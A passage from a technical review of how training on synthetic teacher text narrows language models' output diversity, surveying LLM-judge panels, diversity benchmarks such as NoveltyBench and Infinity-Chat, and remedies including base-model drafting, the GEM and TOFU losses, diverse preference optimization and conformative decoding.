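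Another improvement is to replace the single judge with a panel. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, averaged the scores of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On Arena-Hard's requests, the panel's results correlated with Chatbot Arena's human rankings at 0.917, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 alone. The panel also cost about a seventh as much. As the judge, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while people had ranked it fourth.

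Averaging scores across a panel can offset each judge's bias toward its own style, but it doesn't remove biases that all the judges share, which could include a bias toward familiar text. The comparison also covered only a few models, so the exact size of the panel's advantage is uncertain.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order of answers, their length, their format and the model that wrote them still sway judges. It also describes judges that score one answer higher when reading the two separately, then prefer the other when reading them together. The paper's own judge, trained to resist these effects, agreed with human labels in 76.8% of cases on one test, compared with 69.6% for the model it was built from.

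Judges may be least reliable when a request has many good answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Scores from LLM judges and reward models correlated clearly less with the average human rating among answers of similar quality. Some of that drop is expected, because a narrower range of quality lowers correlations. Still, a reward model that gives different scores to equally good answers will push training towards one of them even though it is no better.

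### Tests that repeat the request

A benchmark can detect a loss of output diversity only if it collects several answers to the same request. The table compares the four tests above with two that collect several answers.

| Test | Requests | Answers per request from each model | What the main score reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-Bench | 80 | 1 | Quality beside a rival's answer |
| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | 1 | Quality from 1 to 10 |
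| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 1 | Wins against a GPT-4 model, corrected for length |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 1 | Wins against an older GPT-4 model |
| NoveltyBench | 1,100 | 10 | Number of different answers, and their usefulness |
| Infinity-Chat | 100 | 50 | Similarity of answers, within and between models |

NoveltyBench combines 100 requests that its developers chose with 1,000 from real users. Two answers count as different if someone who has read one would probably benefit from reading the other. Naming another African capital counts as a different answer, but retelling the same story with new character names doesn't. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier to sort each model's ten answers to a request into groups. Each group counts as one distinct answer.

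GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten, Gemini 2.0 Pro 2.25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five answers the paper prints. Small models gave more varied answers. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 averaged 6.74 distinct answers, compared with 3.20 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

To separate useful variety from mistakes, the benchmark also has a utility score. It imagines a user who reads one answer and then asks for another with probability $p$, which the researchers set at 0.8. If $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 for a new answer and 0 for a repeat, the utility of $k$ answers is

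$$U = \frac{1-p}{1-p^k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times has a NoveltyBench utility of 2.24, because the nine repeats add nothing. A model that gives ten different answers of quality 6 has a utility of 6. On MT-Bench, the first model would score 10 and the second 6. If $p$ were 0, the user would never ask again, $U$ would equal the quality of the first answer, and NoveltyBench would measure the same thing as MT-Bench.

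The small Llama model had a high count of different answers, but its utility was only 2.81 because many of them were poor. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had the highest utility, 4.63. The quality part of the utility score comes from a reward model calibrated against GPT-4's MT-Bench scores, so it may share some of GPT-4's biases.

The classifier is another source of error. It matched human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs, although an appendix gives 71%. An answer counts as new only if the classifier judges it different from a member of every existing group, so mistakes add up. If the classifier wrongly merged one in ten pairs of different answers, a model with ten different answers would receive a count of only about seven.

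Unlike most tests of variety, NoveltyBench has a human comparison. Eight of its developers answered the 100 chosen requests, and together their answers were more varied than eight samples from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 2.0 Pro. All eight worked or studied at one university, so a broader group would probably have differed more. But one person asked eight times would presumably vary less than eight people, since someone with a favourite car would keep naming it. For advice, users may also want a consistent answer.

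Infinity-Chat contains 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues used 100 of them to compare models, collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. Fifty answers include more of a model's rare ideas than a smaller sample would. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair.

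Schaeffer and colleagues used metaphors on twelve topics to test newer models and found a similar average of 0.805 within models. They also found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas score above 0.8. Infinity-Chat has human ratings of the models' answers but no human answers to the same requests, so researchers can use it to rank models by how much they repeat themselves but not to tell whether people would repeat themselves less. NoveltyBench's groups are easier to interpret, although they depend on an imperfect classifier.

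Both studies compared finished assistants, so neither isolates the effect of a teacher's text. A comparison of students trained on different teachers' text would need to use students of the same size, because size strongly affected the NoveltyBench counts.

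## Whether diversity can be kept or restored

Remedies can help test the rival explanations for the loss of diversity. If students become more varied when only their training text changes, the text mattered. If the same text produces a more varied student under a different training method, the text can't be the whole cause. If a new prompt restores variety without any training, the model never lost the ability to produce it. These tests are imperfect because a remedy can work without addressing the cause, as when a higher sampling temperature adds variety regardless of why it was lost.

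### Drafts from a base model

Developers usually generate training text with an instruction-tuned model, although base models tend to write more varied text. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. A base model drafts a new example from three existing ones, and a tuned model then corrects the draft without changing its theme. One draft was a mathematics problem in which 45 pupils travel in buses that hold 23 each. Its solution used one bus and put the other 22 pupils in the school's van. The tuned model rewrote the question to rule out a van and changed the answer to two buses.

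Embedding similarity between problems averaged 0.313 for the Llama 3.1 70B base model and 0.421 for its tuned version. When the tuned model corrected the base model's drafts, their similarity barely changed, so it removed errors without removing much variety. This suggests that the base model's extra variety was not mostly error, although embeddings may mainly reflect a problem's theme, which the tuned model was told to keep.

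The researchers then generated 1,000 problems with each method and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on each set. The table shows how many of 500 grade-school problems from GSM8K each student solved.

| Source of the training problems | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 21.8% |
| Tuned Llama 70B | 17.8% |
| Base Llama 70B | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| People | 26.6% |
| Tuned Llama drafts, tuned Llama corrects | 25.4% |
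| Base Llama drafts, tuned Llama corrects | 29.8% |
| Tuned Llama drafts, GPT-4o corrects | 30.8% |
| Base Llama drafts, GPT-4o corrects | 35.8% |

Using a base model for the drafts added 4.4 points with one corrector and 5.0 with the other. With 500 test problems, neither gain is statistically clear on its own, though both are in the same direction. Having the tuned Llama correct its own drafts had already added 7.6 points, so correction accounts for much of BARE's advantage.

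The tuned model also caught up once it could draw on about 100 seed examples instead of three. Varied human examples can therefore substitute for a base model. These results suggest that post-training reduces the variety of what a teacher writes and that this can make its text less useful. They don't show that the student's own answers became more varied, because the researchers measured only its accuracy.

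### Personas and a record of earlier output

A persona prompt tells the teacher to write as a particular character, such as a retired engineer. Zhu and colleagues found that personas lowered the similarity of GPT-4o's mathematics problems from 0.427 to 0.308, about the base model's level, but did not lower the similarity of its emails (0.574 without personas, 0.580 with). Even in mathematics, most of the added variety was in the story around the calculation. A student trained on the persona problems solved 24% of the test, compared with 22% for plain GPT-4o problems and 33% when GPT-4o corrected an 8-billion-parameter base model's drafts. Two datasets with about the same similarity, as measured by an embedding model, can therefore differ a lot in what a student learns from them.

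Teachers also repeat themselves because each new request starts with no record of their earlier output. Lingo and Chhajer (2026) supply that record in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*. Their software requests ideas in 200 batches of five. Each prompt lists recent ideas, overused themes and neglected categories, and includes a challenge, such as dropping the assumption that packaging is disposable. The software rejects any idea whose embedding similarity to an earlier one is above 0.85. It also prompts the model to estimate how likely another model is to produce the same idea, and discards the idea if the estimate is 10% or higher.

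Without the record of earlier ideas, 34% of GPT-5 mini's exam questions in the last 50 batches nearly duplicated one from the first 50. The figure was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for packaging ideas. The full method reduced all three to zero, but its filter guarantees this because it uses the same threshold as the measure. The filter's rejection rate is more informative. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the filter rejected 30.1% of packaging ideas as duplicates when the prompt stayed the same and 11.0% when the prompt changed with the record. The teacher could write new ideas, but it needed information about the ones it had already used.

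The method costs about $0.50 per 1,000 candidate ideas. Its effect on student models is unclear. Classifiers trained on the ideas did better for packaging and much worse for exam questions, where too few examples remained. Lingo and Chhajer tested each classifier on items from its own dataset, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of the datasets.

### The same text with a different loss

A sharper test of the teacher's role keeps its text and changes how the student learns from it. With the usual SFT loss, training on "I like coffee" makes even a sensible alternative such as "tea" less likely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, propose a loss called GEM that takes probability mainly from the strongest rivals and pushes less as the training token becomes the favourite. If an answer makes up a share $q(y)$ of the training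 text, the ideal student gives it the probability

$$p^*(y) \propto q(y)^{\beta}$$

The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.7. If 80% of the metaphors in the training text are rivers and 20% are thieves, the ideal student uses rivers about 73% of the time, so its metaphors are more varied than those in the text.

Researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on answers by GPT-4, Llama 2 chat models and others. Fine-tuning with GEM raised the entropy of the student's output from 0.42 to 0.76. A single answer was about as good as before, with a win rate against GPT-4 of 24.9% compared with 24.5%. The chance that at least one of 100 programs was correct rose from 75.5% to 82.5%.

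Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM has the same gradient as the usual loss applied to the student's probabilities at a temperature of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.7$, a GEM student would therefore, after perfect training, match an ordinary student run at a temperature of $1/0.7$, or about 1.43. Real fine-tuning doesn't reach that point, so the two can differ, but some of GEM's benefit may come from a built-in rise in temperature.

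Their own loss, TOFU, adds weight to tokens that the student still predicts poorly, so that the student also learns rare patterns. They tested it on Alpaca's examples, which all came from one teacher. The table shows results for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral base model. Lower Self-BLEU means less repetition, and an LLM judge scored quality out of 5.

| Training | Self-BLEU, stories | Quality, stories | Self-BLEU, short requests | Quality, short requests |
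|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Usual loss | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |

TOFU avoided nearly all the added repetition in stories and almost three quarters of it in answers to short requests, with a small loss of quality. Because the teacher's text was the same throughout, this is some of the best evidence that the usual training method itself reduces diversity. The teacher's text may also reduce it, but no student was trained on human answers to the same requests, so the results can't show whether it does. Self-BLEU measures only wording, but TOFU students also gave more distinct answers on NoveltyBench.

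The drop in quality was sometimes larger in mathematics. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, TOFU raised the share of GSM8K problems solved at least once from 81.7% to 88.0%, but the average success rate per attempt fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. Another loss function in the comparison produced the most varied stories, with a Self-BLEU of 3.7, but their quality score was only 2.5, well below the base model's.

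A developer can also divide one teacher's text among several students. Wen and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Synthesize, Partition, then Adapt*, found that LoRA training on 15% of a set of 75,000 programming examples gave about the same accuracy as training on the whole set. They grouped the examples by their influence on the model, trained a separate LoRA adapter on each group, and drew answers from different adapters, which gives some variety even at temperature 0. The examples all came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so one teacher's text evidently contained differences that a single student trained on all of it would have blended.

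### Rewarding unusual answers

If preference training narrows a model because its pairs favour common answers, choosing other pairs should help. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to a request and score them with a reward model. They choose the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one and the most common of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one, then train with ordinary DPO.

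They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which named more than 10% of its invented characters Astrid. Across names, birthplaces and occupations, the number of different values was 24.1% of the number of valid answers. This ratio fell to 8.5% after DPO on freshly sampled answers but rose to 54.1% with the new pairs, at about the same reward score.

The gain was smaller for longer text. When the models listed five words for a story, the method produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, while the reward score fell by 6.4%. When Llama then wrote full paragraphs from those words, the advantage shrank to 15%.

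This supports the preference-training explanation, because the optimizer was the same and only the choice of pairs differed. *DIVE* (2025) reports a similar pattern in preliminary experiments, where the variety of a model's answers after training depended more on the selected examples than on the whole pool. Llama had already gone through post-training, so the variety that Lanchantin and colleagues recovered must have survived it, at least as low-probability answers.

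### A teacher with two favourite answers

When a student can see the teacher's probabilities, developers must also choose how to measure the gap between the two models. For a teacher $q$ and a student $p$, the forward and reverse KL divergences are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

SFT lowers the forward divergence, which is large if the student rarely writes something the teacher often writes. The reverse divergence is large if the student often writes something the teacher rarely would.

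Suppose a teacher uses a river in 49.5% of its metaphors, a thief in 49.5%, and a muddled mixture of the two in 1%. A small student can't copy this exactly and can learn only one of two patterns:

| Student's river, thief and muddled metaphors | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the student that uses both good metaphors, even though it writes nonsense a third of the time. Reverse KL favours the student that sticks to the river metaphor and almost never writes nonsense. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the same trade-off in earlier DPO experiments, where reverse KL gave the best accuracy but the worst diversity.

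The contrast depends on the student being unable to match the teacher perfectly, since a perfect match would make both divergences zero. Li and colleagues argue that, for language models, both divergences are fairly easy to optimize and lead to the same solution when estimated properly.

On-policy distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the student's own answers, often uses the reverse divergence. A student that almost never mentions a thief will rarely get feedback on thieves, so it may keep writing about the river. Consistent with this, *Solving Without Stopping* found that such training mostly made a student more reliable on problems it could already solve, though that reliability is useful in mathematics.

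There is also a reason to expect on-policy distillation to preserve variety. Suppose a student already matches its teacher, with half its answers about rivers and half about thieves. SFT trains it on one sampled answer at a time and, as *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) explains, treats each sampled token as if its probability should be 1, so each example pushes the student away from its teacher. On-policy distillation compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's, which already match, so there is nothing to correct.

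*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that the noise in forward matching doesn't vanish as a student approaches its target. The paper gives this as a possible reason why on-policy distillation beats SFT when the student starts close to the target. It also argues that the noise can build up during long reinforcement learning runs and cause diversity collapse.

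On-policy distillation may therefore preserve variety when the student starts close to its teacher and reduce it when the student is too small or too different. One could check this by training students both ways from the same teacher and sampling each many times on open-ended requests.

### Recovering variety without training

Verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues' remedy for typicality bias, changes only the prompt. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A model that answers "river" in nearly every separate conversation might assign 0.5 to a river, 0.3 to a thief and 0.2 to a sculptor, so half the draws would give an answer other than the river.

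Asking for several answers seems to matter more than asking for their probabilities. Jain and colleagues had already doubled the number of different creative answers from GPT-4o by asking for five at once, with almost no loss of quality. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers for GPT-4o, and adding probabilities lowered this to 87.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding probabilities raised coverage from 92.4% to 93.8%. In Lingo and Chhajer's study, a model's stated probabilities were almost unrelated to how typical its ideas were (a correlation of −0.065 with distance from the average idea).

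These methods also don't combine easily with every system. *DIVERGE* (2026) found that simply adding diversity prompts to a model that retrieves documents before answering worked poorly. Still, a fully trained assistant that can list good alternatives on request hasn't lost them. Its training has made them unlikely as a first answer, and either pretraining preferences or preference training could explain this.

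Conformative decoding, from Peeperkorn and colleagues, uses the base model to increase variety at each token. After top-p sampling narrows the tuned model's options, the method averages the two models' log-probabilities for the remaining tokens. Suppose the tuned model assigns probabilities of 0.80 to "river", 0.16 to "thief" and 0.04 to "sculptor", while the base model assigns 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A top-p of 0.95 removes "sculptor", and averaging lowers river's share of the remaining probability from 83% to 72%.

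In their story test, stories written from the same prompt became modestly but significantly more varied in four of five models, and quality held steady or improved slightly. The fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, became less varied in its wording. Averaging before removing unlikely tokens increased variety further, but the stories were often poor. The base model therefore had useful variety that tuning had suppressed, along with much error. Running two models at once also takes more computation.

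### Remedies for whole conversations

Most of these tests involved single answers, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) generated whole conversations between tutors and students, or between people in distress and their supporters. A small network first plans the order of speakers and moves, such as a tutor's hint followed by a student's confusion. A language model then writes the words.

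The planner is a generative flow network, which learns to choose each plan $x$ with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$P(x) = \frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'} R(x')}$$

The method picks plans in proportion to their rewards, which measure how closely each plan resembles real conversations. If three plans have rewards of 5, 3 and 2, it picks them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning would do best by always picking the first.

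The researchers also trained a planner of the same design on the same reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives results for tutoring conversations worded by GPT-5.6 Terra. Fidelity is the share of generated conversations that resemble typical real ones, and coverage is how much of the range of real conversations the generated ones span.

| Source of the conversations | Fidelity | Coverage |
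|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Language model alone | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning planner | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Flow network planner | 0.87 | 0.57 |

Changing only the training objective more than tripled coverage. This is strong evidence that maximizing reward can itself cause narrowing, though in a small planner and not a chat assistant. But the new objective also produced more unusual conversations, with 11.7% further from the real data than any real conversation, compared with 0.6% for the reinforcement learning planner. The scores also rely partly on the planned moves, and the researchers didn't check whether the finished text followed them.

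They used the conversations to train classifiers, but did not train an assistant. The classifiers were better at predicting whether a student's confusion had been resolved than classifiers trained on the other synthetic sets. Among the methods that change a student model's training, GEM had the test closest to ordinary chat, using 805 AlpacaEval requests, but each had only one turn. Lingo and Chhajer list dialogue among the tasks they haven't tried. None of these experiments shows whether a remedy keeps an assistant's replies varied several turns into an ordinary conversation, when its own earlier answers are part of the prompt.
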